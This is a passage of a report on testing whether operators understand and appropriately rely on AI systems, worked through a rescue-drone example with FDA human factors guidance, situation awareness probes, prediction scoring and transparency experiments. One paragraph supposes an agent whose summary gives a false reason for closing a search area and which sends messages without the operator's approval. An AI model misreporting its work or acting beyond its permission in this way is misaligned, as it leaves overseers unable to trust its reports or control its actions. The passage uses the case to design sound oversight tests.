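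One session shows how people treat a system that is new to them. By the tenth flight, an operator has a mental model of the system and perhaps some bad habits. FDA matches the number of uses in a test to real life. For a public defibrillator, one attempt is enough, because a real user gets only one. Where users need practice to become proficient, participants may use the device several times, with observations and an interview each time. One of FDA's hypothetical cases is a user who ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false alarms. A session with a newcomer would miss this, unless the testers first exposed the newcomer to the false alarms. For the drone, a sensible plan might be to bring the same volunteers back for four or five flights and introduce the first seeded error only after they have gained some confidence in the drone.

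The think-aloud method also needs to change. FDA accepts it in formative work but rules it out in validation tests, because people don't narrate in real use. How far it distorts behaviour depends on what the facilitator asks for. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 comparisons in 2011 and found that voicing one's thoughts left accuracy unchanged, while having to describe or explain them improved performance. Their studies covered many kinds of task and did not focus on reliance on AI, but the second finding is a concern here. A facilitator who asks "why did you accept that one?" gives the operator a reason to look at the next image more carefully, which may reduce the over-reliance the session was meant to detect. It is safer to let the operator fly in silence and then comment on a recording of the screen.

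Testers can start before the AI exists by using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the system. The volunteer sees flags and mode changes on a mock-up, while a colleague in the next room produces them by hand from a script. The rescue team could try three ways of announcing sweep mode in an afternoon, and could place seeded errors where it wanted them. The weakness is that people make different mistakes from software. A colleague improvising false flags will tend to choose rocks that look a bit like a person, whereas a real image classifier might flag an empty patch of snow with complete confidence. The hidden person may also be slower or more sensible than the software. The script should therefore draw on errors that similar systems have made. The team should also tell volunteers about the deception afterwards. Findings about the display may well hold for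 the finished product, but findings about reliance apply only to the simulated drone, so the team has to collect them again with the real one.

### Medical devices as a worked case

FDA has three documents relevant to such tests. They are recommendations, and manufacturers may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* | How to design and test for safe use | Final; issued February 2016, revised August 2026 |
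| *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* | Which of the evidence to send to FDA | Final; issued May 2026, applied from 1 August 2026 |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* | What to submit for devices containing AI | Draft of January 2025, still a draft in July 2026 |

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaces the edition quoted so far. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the revision updates definitions, shortens the section on documentation and drops a model report. The consultancy and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) both say the core expectations still stand. Neither lists any change to the group sizes or test methods from 2016. FDA has put completion of the AI draft on its "B-list" of planned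 guidances, which it works through as resources permit.

The process begins with identifying critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if the user did them wrongly or not at all. FDA selects them by severity rather than likelihood, because manufacturers can rarely estimate how likely a use error is and often don't foresee it until they watch someone make it. The validation test includes every critical task. For the drone, these would include responding to a flag that shows a real person, marking a slope as searched, and probably reading the battery level, since the change of mode depends on it.

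Observation cannot test everything an operator needs to know. A nurse may need to know never to use a certain device in an oxygen-rich room, but watching her in an ordinary room doesn't show whether she knows it. FDA calls this a knowledge task and has the tester ask the participant open, neutrally worded questions about it. For the rescue team, a knowledge task would be answering "What can you conclude about a slope the drone has covered in sweep mode?" The answer shows what an operator knows when asked, which may differ from what she has in mind while working with a flag open. The next section covers probes during the task, which address that difference.

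Validation needs at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or differ in ways likely to affect how they use the device. If one volunteer flies the drone while a coordinator at base reads the map of searched areas, the team needs 15 participants for each role, or 30 in total. After the sessions, the team has to trace each serious error to its cause. FDA does not accept better instructions or extra training as a remedy unless new test data show that they work. It allows testers to dismiss an error as an artefact of the test, but says that a report that dismisses many errors this way may call for another test in more realistic conditions.

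FDA's AI draft widens usability to include whether users "consistently and correctly receive, understand, interpret, and apply information" about the device, which covers most of the report's five questions. The draft defines transparency as communicating relevant information about performance and design so that the people concerned can understand it and act on it. This includes packaging, labels and training as well as the display. A manufacturer who relies on such information to control a risk should show that users can find it and apply it. For complex devices, the draft suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the AI's outputs and what they did next. Where a person makes the final decision, FDA may also want evidence of how the person and device perform together, for example from a study in which doctors read the same kind of scans with and without the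 software.

The draft warns that explanations can significantly mislead users if manufacturers don't design them well and validate them with the intended group. It is less careful when it cites as a benefit that transparency information has more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, since greater willingness is a benefit only if the device is worth using.

A larger gap appears when the AI changes but the screen does not. FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) sorts submissions into three categories. In a public briefing on it, staff gave the example of a manufacturer that improves the algorithm in software for detecting gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the interface, users, uses, surroundings, training and labelling unchanged. This falls into the lightest category, which requires only a conclusion and a short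 summary. But a doctor who has used the old version for a year has learned what it tends to miss. If the new version finds more lesions overall but misses a kind that the old one caught, she will look in the wrong places, and testing the unchanged screen with new users would not reveal the problem.

The category determines only what the manufacturer submits. FDA staff confirmed at the same briefing that it doesn't change the testing standard, and manufacturers still have to validate design changes. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, adds that reviewers expect to see the results of human factors studies and may ask for them anyway. However, the changes that move a product out of the lightest category don't include a change in the pattern of the AI's mistakes, which matters most for calibrated reliance.

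### Easy to use and still misread

Operators can rate a system as easy to use while misreading it. FDA describes participants who make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints in the interview. In one of its hypothetical cases, users type a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. Entering the number doesn't feel difficult and the device continues, so a user who filled in the SUS at that point would have no reason to give it a low score.

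Hornbæk and Law found the same pattern in a larger body of data. Their 2007 analysis of raw data from 73 usability studies found a correlation of only 0.16 between measures of effectiveness, such as errors, and measures of satisfaction, which means the two share under 3 per cent of their variation. They also found that users' perceptions, such as how long a task seemed to take, generally did not correlate with objective measurements. The studies predate today's AI systems, but AI seems unlikely to strengthen the link, since its errors often look exactly like its successes.

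With AI advice, a design that reduces over-reliance can get worse usability ratings. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before they accepted the AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced over-reliance, and participants gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced it most. A team choosing between these displays on ratings alone would have picked one that left more over-reliance. This was one experiment, which used its own rating questions instead of the SUS, and it does not show that people dislike every safeguard. A clearer mode label, for example, might reduce over-reliance and also improve ratings.

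Suppose 15 volunteers give the drone an average SUS score of 82.5, but nine of them mark the wooded slope as searched after the drone has covered it in sweep mode. Both results are valid, and the second is a failure on a critical task. The team should also compare the ratings of the nine with those of the other six. If the nine gave higher scores, it is probably because they had less work to do, since the six who noticed the change had to send the drone back over the trees.

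## Tests of whether operators notice and understand what the AI is doing

Nine of the 15 volunteers marked the wooded slope as searched when the drone had only swept it. Some may not have seen the word SWEEP, and others may have seen it without knowing that sweep pictures can miss a person under trees. A bigger label would help only those who missed the word. Testers can find out which problem they have by giving operators questions and tasks with right answers, and scoring their responses against what the drone was doing.

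### Did the operator notice?

In a 2007 study of how airline pilots monitor their automation, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens used an eye tracker, which records where a person looks and when. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour simulator scenario in which the automation did several things that called for a response. The researchers also recorded each pilot's actions and afterwards tested what the pilot knew about the automation. Mumaw (2000), presenting what appears to be the same study, describes ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles.

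The pilots watched basic flight readings much more than the labels showing how the automation was set. They often failed to check modes they had selected or to notice changes the automation made on its own.

A gaze record can make operators seem more aware than they are. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* describes a test in which the experimenters put a cruising aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which would keep it from starting down at the planned point. To descend on time, the pilot had to change the mode to VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots did so. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing, and many of the pilots who failed to descend were surprised. If the four who corrected the mode also looked at the label, a tester with only the gaze record would have credited 13 pilots with noticing it.

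The study covered one type of aircraft, and the experimenters created the fault on purpose, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions elsewhere. But it does show that even professional pilots who fly only that type can look at a label without understanding its consequences.

Many aviation studies report the share of time that pilots spend looking at each display, but this measure omits when they looked. A drone operator could spend 5 per cent of a flight looking at the corner where the mode appears, all of it before the mode changes. To test whether she noticed the change, the tester should check whether she looked at the corner within, say, ten seconds of the word SWEEP appearing.

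Even then, she may have been thinking about something else or listening to the radio. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment in which almost half the viewers of a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the action they were following. She may also have noticed something without looking directly at it, because people pick up some changes, especially movement, from the edge of their vision. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 review of 14 earlier reviews, reports that only four of ten studies found a significant correlation between any eye-tracking measure and the scores from probes that stopped the task. It also reports that changing light makes eye trackers less reliable outside the laboratory, which would be a problem on a mountain.

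A team without an eye tracker can ask operators to call out anything unexpected. This works best with crews who already talk to each other about what the machine is doing, because other crews would learn from the instruction what to watch for.

Mumaw and Billman suggest that the operator's actions may be the best evidence. The test must then include an event that operators would respond to differently depending on whether they noticed it. Accepting a genuine flag doesn't show that an operator noticed the mode change, because one who missed it would accept the flag too. Ordering a second pass over the trees is much better evidence, but some operators might do that for every wooded slope, so the tester still has to ask what they knew.

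### Stopping the task to ask

Military programmes commonly require a new system to maintain or improve its operators' situation awareness, but Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that there is no single standard way to measure it. The best-known probe method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed for simulators. It would work as follows for the drone.

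1. The testers list what the operator needs to know at each of Endsley's three levels and turn the list into questions.
2. The operator runs a simulated search, which the testers freeze at a moment she cannot predict.
3. They blank every screen.
4. They ask a selection of the questions.
5. They restore the screens and let the search continue until the next freeze.
6. They score her answers against the simulator's record or, where the record doesn't settle the matter, against the judgement of experts who could see everything.

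A perception question might be "Which mode is the drone in?" A comprehension question might be "Could the pictures it is taking now miss someone lying under trees?", and a projection question might be "Which part of the search area will it leave uncovered when it turns for home?" According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should cover only things relevant to the operator's awareness, and it should be easy to decide whether an answer is right, which would rule out "Is the drone searching well?"

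Testers should report each level of awareness separately. Suppose they freeze the search once for each of 12 operators. Eleven name the mode correctly, seven know what it means for the pictures, and three can say what the drone will leave uncovered. The mode label works, and the team should spend its effort on showing what will happen next. A combined score of 21 out of 36, or 58 per cent, would wrongly suggest mediocre awareness at all three levels.

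The questions also have to cover many topics. If every freeze includes the mode question, operators will start watching the mode, and by the third freeze the testers will be measuring how well people prepare for the test. Mixing in questions about the weather, the ground parties and the radio traffic makes it harder for operators to prepare.

### Asking while the task continues

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed, leaves the task running and the screens visible. The tester signals that a question is waiting, the operator accepts it when she is ready, and the tester then asks it and times her answer. The delay before she accepts roughly indicates how busy she is, and the time she takes to answer shows how readily she can find the information. If the question is which mode the system is in, an operator who already knows might answer in one second,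 one who knows where to look in two, and one who has to search the screen in six.

SPAM and SAGAT rest on different ideas of awareness. An operator who checks the mode label whenever it matters may work perfectly well but do badly on SAGAT, which blanks the screen before the questions. SPAM leaves the screen on, so she can do well by knowing where to look. But asking "Which mode is it in?" while the label is showing also prompts her to look, so the test can't show whether she would have checked on her own. SAGAT is therefore better for testing whether operators catch changes unprompted, and SPAM for testing whether they can find information when they want it.

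Endsley compared the two methods in a 2021 meta-analysis. Her main measure was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that the researchers had expected, for example between two displays. *Measuring Situation Awareness* gives these results:

| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies that detected the expected difference | 85.5% of 152; 94% of the 64 that used the method as intended | 64% |
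| Studies that found harm to performance or workload, of those that checked | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Predicts performance | Yes | Yes |

The 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended froze the scenario, analysed results by level of situation awareness or by question, and had enough participants. Others put all their questions at the end or froze the task only once or twice, which seems to have made them less sensitive.

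SAGAT has the better figures, but Endsley, who made the comparison, also invented SAGAT. Sensitivity is a fair measure only if the expected differences were real. If a new display did not improve awareness, a method that correctly showed no difference would count as having failed. Studies that found no difference may also have gone unpublished, which would make both methods look more sensitive than they are.

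Critics of SAGAT object that it tests memory, since operators must recall their answers. However, SAGAT scores showed no relationship with working memory in the meta-analysis, and Endsley reported in 1995 that people could still answer such questions five or six minutes into a freeze. This is good evidence that the scores do not simply reflect who has a better memory, but it doesn't answer the objection that some operators sensibly leave information on the screen instead of memorizing it.

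Critics also object that freezes disrupt the work. Other reviews covered by *Measuring Situation Awareness* found that SAGAT is intrusive and may change the awareness it measures, and a construction study found SPAM less intrusive. None of the 11 studies in Endsley's count found harm from freezes, though small studies can easily miss small effects. Evaluators can check for disruption by running some searches without freezes and comparing the results.

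SPAM scores correlate with workload, so a slow answer may come from a busy operator rather than an unaware one. Operators can also put off a question until things calm down, so testers learn the least about busy periods, which they are especially interested in.

Neither method suits every setting. Testers can't freeze a real drone flight, so live tests usually need questions asked while the operator works. The coordinator at base, who knows about the test, could radio "What's it doing now?" at a time the testers have chosen. Since coordinators ask this anyway, the question adds little work and doesn't reveal that the testers are especially interested in the mode.

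Probe scores are safer for comparing groups than for grading individuals. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT scores, which measures how closely people's scores on different questions rise and fall together, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 0.7 is a common minimum. Low consistency can be acceptable, because someone who knows the battery level may not know where the ground party is. But it makes a handful of questions a poor basis for deciding who may fly the drone.

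### How much awareness matters for the result

Measures of situation awareness correlate only modestly with performance, so better awareness may not bring much better searches. Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, which means the two share about 7 per cent of their variation. Individual results could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.60, and none of the ten kinds of measure averaged more than a medium correlation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which covers 87 studies, calls the relationship moderate.

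These results qualify Endsley's finding, mentioned earlier, that awareness predicted performance in 47 studies, because a link found in many studies can still be weak. Search results also depend on factors other than the team's awareness of the drone, such as whether the nearest ground party is two hours away or the walker is waving from a meadow. Testers therefore need to measure both awareness and search results, rather than use search results as a stand-in for awareness or assume that a display which raises probe scores will help teams find more walkers.

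### Testing the mental model

A probe shows what an operator knows at one moment. If she says "search mode" when the drone is in sweep mode, she is wrong about its current state. If she correctly says "sweep mode" but then trusts the coarse pictures, her mental model is probably wrong, and testers can examine that before or after the flight.

The simplest method is a knowledge test. Sarter and colleagues asked pilots after their flights how each version of the VNAV mode behaves, to see whether they knew enough to act on the mode label once they had read it. A rescue team could ask operators "What makes the drone leave search mode?" and "What happens if you give the 'hold' command while it is flying home?" Open questions are better than multiple choice because a list of options may suggest an answer the operator would not have thought of during a rescue.

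Combining knowledge tests with probes helps to locate the problem:

| Named the mode during the task? | Knew afterwards what it does? | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Something later, such as workload or a deliberate choice |
| Yes | No | Training, or a label that does not convey its meaning |
| No | Yes | The signal, or too much else to attend to |
| No | No | Both, and improving the label alone will not be enough |

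Some knowledge questions should cover the system's limits. The tester describes or shows a series of situations and asks how likely the drone is to find the person in each: someone in a red jacket on grass, someone in a white jacket on snow, someone sitting under a spruce. As with seeded errors, the series needs plenty of situations that the drone handles well.

In a teach-back, the operator explains the system to somebody else in her own words. Health workers use this method to check whether patients have understood their instructions. An operator might brief a colleague who has never seen the drone, while two testers independently mark her explanation against a list of points. A teach-back can reveal false beliefs that testers would not have thought to ask about, such as the belief that the drone speeds up when it is confident that an area is empty. However, the method tends to favor fluent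 speakers, and it can underrate some experienced operators who handle a machine expertly but can't explain it.

Prediction tasks avoid this problem. The tester shows the operator a situation and asks what the AI will do before it does it. Researchers who study explanations of AI call this forward simulation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) is an early example with careful controls. People first predicted a model's outputs for a set of cases, then studied other examples with explanations, and then predicted the original cases again. Because the cases were the same, the researchers could attribute any improvement to the explanations. They showed no explanations in either prediction round, since an explanation beside a test case may give away the answer. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, people saw an input and the model's output, and predicted what the model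 would do if the input changed in a particular way.

### Scoring predictions

Suppose an operator looks at 40 images and predicts whether the drone will flag each one. She gets 30 right (75 per cent). But the drone flags 28 of the 40, so someone who knew nothing about the drone and always guessed "flag" would get 28 right (70 per cent). She beats that score by two images, while a perfect score would beat it by 12, so she has made a sixth of the possible improvement.

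The tester should then look separately at the images the drone flagged and the ones it passed over. Suppose the operator correctly predicted the drone's decision on 25 of the 28 flagged images and 5 of the 12 others.

| | Drone flagged it (28) | Drone passed over it (12) | Total correct | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | 25 (89%) | 5 (42%) | 30 (75%) | 65% |
| Always "flag" | 28 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 28 (70%) | 50% |

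She said "no flag" eight times and was right five times. If she had made those eight guesses at random, she would have had about a 4 per cent chance of getting at least five right. So she probably does know something about what the drone overlooks, though this is hard to see from the comparison of 75 with 70. She still did not predict seven of the 12 omissions, which are the ones that matter to a team looking for a missing person. The total would be easier to interpret if the test set had equal numbers of flags and omissions.

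An operator can also use a shortcut that is harder to spot. When the drone is usually right, she can predict its answers by judging each image herself and assuming it will agree. If the drone is right on 90 per cent of the images and she judges them all correctly, she will score 90 per cent without understanding the drone at all. To account for this, Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong. A rescue team can do the same, and should report the score on the drone's mistakes separately, because an operator who can predict those mistakes knows when to overrule it.

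### People think they understand more than they do

Operators' ratings of their own understanding are much easier to collect than probe scores, but often bear little relation to them. The most popular self-rating of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that some studies found moderate correlations between SART and probe scores, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley argues that self-ratings mainly reflect confidence and workload. They also depend on how the task turned out. An operator who finds the walker by luck will probably still remember having had a good grasp of the search.

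One study used a method that collects true-or-false answers and confidence ratings together. Accuracy correlated negatively with SART self-ratings, while confidence correlated positively. This fits Endsley's view of what self-ratings measure, but a single study cannot establish that people who feel more aware are actually less so.

People also tend to believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) tested for this illusion in people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants saw how much each factor had contributed to particular outputs of an AI model, and had to work out from this how the model behaved in general. They rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it.

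Being tested may lower the confidence even of people who understood well, so the drop in ratings alone does not show how wrong they were at the start. But it does mean that a rating collected right after someone has read an explanation is likely to be too high. Testers who want a rating should ask for it both before and after the test questions.

It also helps to ask operators how sure they are of each answer. Two operators may both get the mode question wrong, but the one who is certain that the drone is in search mode is much more dangerous than the one who knows she is unsure, because she will mark the slope as searched without checking the mode first.

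### Users of language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same questions, but the user sees a fluent answer instead of a mode label. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

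Users also have to judge what a model can do beyond the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people revising their expectations of a model on one question after seeing how it did on another. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because a good answer to one question led people to expect too much on others. People seem to generalize from a model's success on a hard equation as they would from a colleague's, although the model's abilities are distributed differently.

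People can also misjudge how much a system has helped them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), working at the AI evaluation organisation METR, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but the measurements showed they had been 19 per cent slower. The tools dated from early 2025, and newer ones may well speed people up. The misjudgement still matters to testers because the programmers had watched the whole process and mistook a slowdown for a speed-up.

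These experiments cover single answers and total working time. When an agent acts over many steps, testers have to ask operators what it did along the way. For example, after an agent has coordinated an afternoon's search for the rescue team, a tester could take away its summary and ask the operator which areas the agent closed, on what evidence, and which messages it sent without asking her. The tester can then check her answers against the log. If the summary gave a false reason for closing the north gully and she repeats it, she believed the summary without understanding the search.

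### When testers cannot write the answer key

All these tests need someone who knows the right answers. Engineers can look up the answers for an autopilot with written rules, but they may not know the limits of a system that has learned its behaviour from data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells American military testers that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include that outputs are unpredictable, that small changes in input can alter them, and that some models are too complex and opaque to inspect. Rapid changes to the system make it even harder to generalise from a particular test.

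Operators' understanding is harder to test when the AI is an agent. Lou and colleagues argue that nobody can fully specify an agent's behaviour beforehand or fully verify it afterwards. An agent develops its plan as it acts, so when a tester asks "What will it do next?", there may be no correct answer. Much of an agent's output is also judged by whether it is suitable, and reasonable people disagree about that.

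This problem is more serious for some questions than for others. Testers can still ask fairly easily about what the system is doing now, provided they ask about things they can record. For example, if a drone's learned controller has no modes, they can ask operators how high the drone is flying and which ground it has photographed in detail.

Testers can make an answer key for operators' predictions without understanding how the system works. They run the system on the test images and record what it does. If its output varies, they can run each image 20 times. An image that the drone flags in all 20 runs makes a fair yes-or-no question. If the drone flags an image in only 13 runs, the right answer is "about two times in three", so the tester should ask the operator how likely the drone is to flag it.

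Operators' knowledge of the AI's limits is harder to mark because testers have to estimate those limits. Suppose the drone finds 12 of 40 people hidden under trees in trials. That is a success rate of 30 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. The tester therefore cannot mark down an operator who says "one in five" or "two in five". An operator who says "nine in ten" is wrong, because that is far above the range. An answer key that separates that answer from the other two is good enough for most purposes.

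Questions about why the system did something are the hardest, because testers cannot use the system's own explanation as the answer key. That explanation may not describe what produced the output. Testers can get some independent evidence by changing one part of the input at a time. If the drone still flags an image after they digitally turn the red jacket grey, "because of the red jacket" is at best an incomplete answer. If they cannot run such a check, they should leave the question out.

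Leaving out uncertain questions makes the scoring fair but limits the test to what the testers already know. An operator could answer every question correctly and still be surprised by a weakness the testers haven't found. An operator who has flown the drone for two years may know about that weakness and lose marks for saying so. When experienced operators keep giving the same "wrong" answer, the testers should check the drone before they correct the operators. They also need to rerun the test cases after every update to keep the answer key current.

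## Controlled experiments on displays and explanations

If operators can name sweep mode but don't know how it affects the pictures, the obvious remedy is to show them more, such as the reason for the change, the ground the drone will leave uncovered and the chance that it misses someone. To measure the effect of the fuller display, testers have to give different displays to otherwise similar operators and compare the results. Otherwise, probes might show that operators with the fuller display understand the drone better only because those operators were more experienced to begin with.

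### How such an experiment works

Suppose the rescue team has two displays. The plain one shows the word SWEEP and the planned route. The full one adds the battery rule, shades the ground where the pictures may miss a person, and counts down to the drone's return. A computer assigns each operator to a display at random, because if operators chose, the most eager might all pick the full one. Both groups use the same drone software and see the same flags, including the same seeded errors, so the display is the only planned difference between them.

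The testers measure understanding, trust, workload and performance separately, since a display can improve one and harm another. They also have to measure performance separately for genuine and false flags. Suppose operators with the plain display accept 80 per cent of the drone's genuine flags and 40 per cent of its false ones, while those with the full display accept 90 and 50 per cent. If four flags in five are genuine, the share of correct decisions rises from 76 to 82 per cent with the full display, but operators catch fewer of the drone's mistakes because they are more willing to accept any flag.

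Such experiments need far more people than a usability session. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

operators, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions in each group who catch a seeded error. If the full display raises that proportion from 50 to 70 per cent, each group needs about 91. With 15 operators per group, the team would have only about one chance in five of detecting the improvement. Giving each operator several seeded errors helps, but ten decisions by one trusting person are worth less than ten decisions by different people, and the analysis has to allow for that.

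Alternatively, every operator can use both displays, with half starting on each. The team then needs fewer people, because it can compare each operator's results on the two displays. But an operator who has learned the battery rule from the full display will still know it when she switches to the plain one.

### Supervising several vehicles

Military researchers have run many of these experiments with people who direct several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had an AI agent recommend a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plans, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the highest also showed what the agent was uncertain about.

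In three of every eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent. The seeded errors were fair because participants could catch them by comparing the plan with the messages.

Performance, trust and perceived usability all rose with transparency, and neither workload nor response time increased. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, reports how often participants accepted the agent's correct recommendations. Adding the reasoning raised the rate by 11 percentage points, to 87 per cent. Adding uncertainty raised it further to 89 per cent, but that increase was not reliable.

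These rates cover only the missions in which the agent was right. A participant who accepted every first choice without reading any messages would score 100 per cent on these missions and be correct in five out of eight missions overall. Anyone using such a study to choose a display also needs the rate of correct rejections.

Bhaskara found five experiments of this kind, and their results do not support a rule about how much information to show. In all three that measured how often people correctly accepted the agent's advice, the rate was lowest at the lowest level of transparency. But in two experiments by Wright and colleagues, adding still more information made performance worse. In one of them, an agent recommended changing a convoy's route because of dense fog, and the fullest display added that the fog report was an hour old, so participants had to guess whether the fog had lifted.

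The results for trust also conflict. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when the display showed uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues, whose participants monitored a robot that accompanied soldiers, found that trust rose when the display showed reasoning, and that adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Theirs was the only one of the five studies to measure situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty.

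Usability ratings also conflict. They rose in Mercado's experiment when the display showed uncertainty, but *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated another interface for managing unmanned vehicles, reports that they seemed to fall while performance improved.

Part of the trouble is that "high transparency" meant showing uncertainty in one experiment, predicted outcomes in three and the age of a report in another. The researchers also changed the form of the display along with its content, adding icons, bar graphs and text boxes, so a confusing graphic could have caused a bad result.

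The number of papers also makes the evidence look broader than it is. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports better team performance and better-calibrated trust at higher transparency, but it summarises tests of two interfaces from the same research programme, one of them for the soldiers' robot. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also found that showing uncertainty did not raise trust any further, but Selkowitz is a co-author, so this may not be independent confirmation.

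*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a later review, covers 17 controlled experiments from a wider range of safety-critical work and finds an overall trend in favour of transparency. The benefits to awareness and performance were most promising where people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised it, and they came without added workload. Operating the rescue drone involves both kinds of work, so the review mildly supports the full display. However, the results varied with the task, the type of agent and how well the designers had built the information into the main display, so the team can't use the overall trend to predict how many more seeded errors its own operators would catch.

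### A clearer model whose mistakes were harder to catch

In the vehicle experiments, a fuller display gave people new facts about the mission and also showed them more of how the agent worked. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) separated the two much more cleanly, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

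Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments in New York with the help of a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bathrooms. The model used only two of these facts for some participants and all eight for others. Half of each group could see how the model turned the facts into a price, for example by adding $350,000 per bathroom. The other half saw a black box that gave only the price. The researchers chose the apartments so that the rounded predictions were the same in every condition, except for one unusual apartment on which the two-fact and eight-fact models differed.

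In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd. One, invented for the test, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it counted the bathrooms without adjusting for the single bedroom.

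Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions, so that design would easily have scored highest on a prediction test. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than other participants followed the eight-fact black box. Participants with a model made better estimates than a comparison group without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model exactly.

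Participants who could see the model's workings corrected its mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than participants who had a black box. The result was the same in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to levels familiar elsewhere in the United States, so New York's unusual prices did not cause it.

One possible explanation is anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have already seen. Participants could see their guess of the model's price when they gave their own. Someone who knew the model's rule could work out a very high price for three bathrooms and then stay near it. Someone with a black box might have assumed that the model allowed for the strange layout, and so started from a lower, more sensible guess.

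The other explanation is overload, since people reading the coefficients (the multipliers in the model's formula) may have paid less attention to the apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they heard about the model, and the disadvantage of the clear models disappeared. This result fits both explanations, because participants had looked at each apartment without distraction and had their own first price as an anchor.

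The fourth experiment helps to separate these two explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor, yet people with the clear model still corrected its mistakes less. The researchers also warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and in this group there was no significant difference between the clear model and the black box. This makes overload the more likely explanation, though the experiment did not measure attention directly.

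The apartment study suggests trying a message on the drone's display such as "dense canopy: check this picture yourself" before filling the screen with explanations. This warning would depend on the system detecting unusual cases. The researchers already knew which apartments were odd, but a drone may fail precisely because it doesn't recognise an unusual slope.

Transparency did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues anticipate the mistake. They could see the large value the model gave to bathrooms, and they used it to design an apartment that would fool the model. Knowing how a system works can therefore help testers and trainers, even when showing its workings during the task distracts operators. The researchers suggest hiding the workings until a user asks for them. They caution that they studied one kind of model, one task and laypeople, and that other users may respond differently.

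### Success on a substitute task

A researcher who had asked only the prediction questions would have recommended the clear two-fact model. Those questions stood in for the real task of setting a good price, but predicting the model's output well did not lead people to set better prices. An operator who can predict the drone's mistakes knows when to overrule it, as the previous section suggested, but with forty flags waiting, she still has to notice when it is making one.

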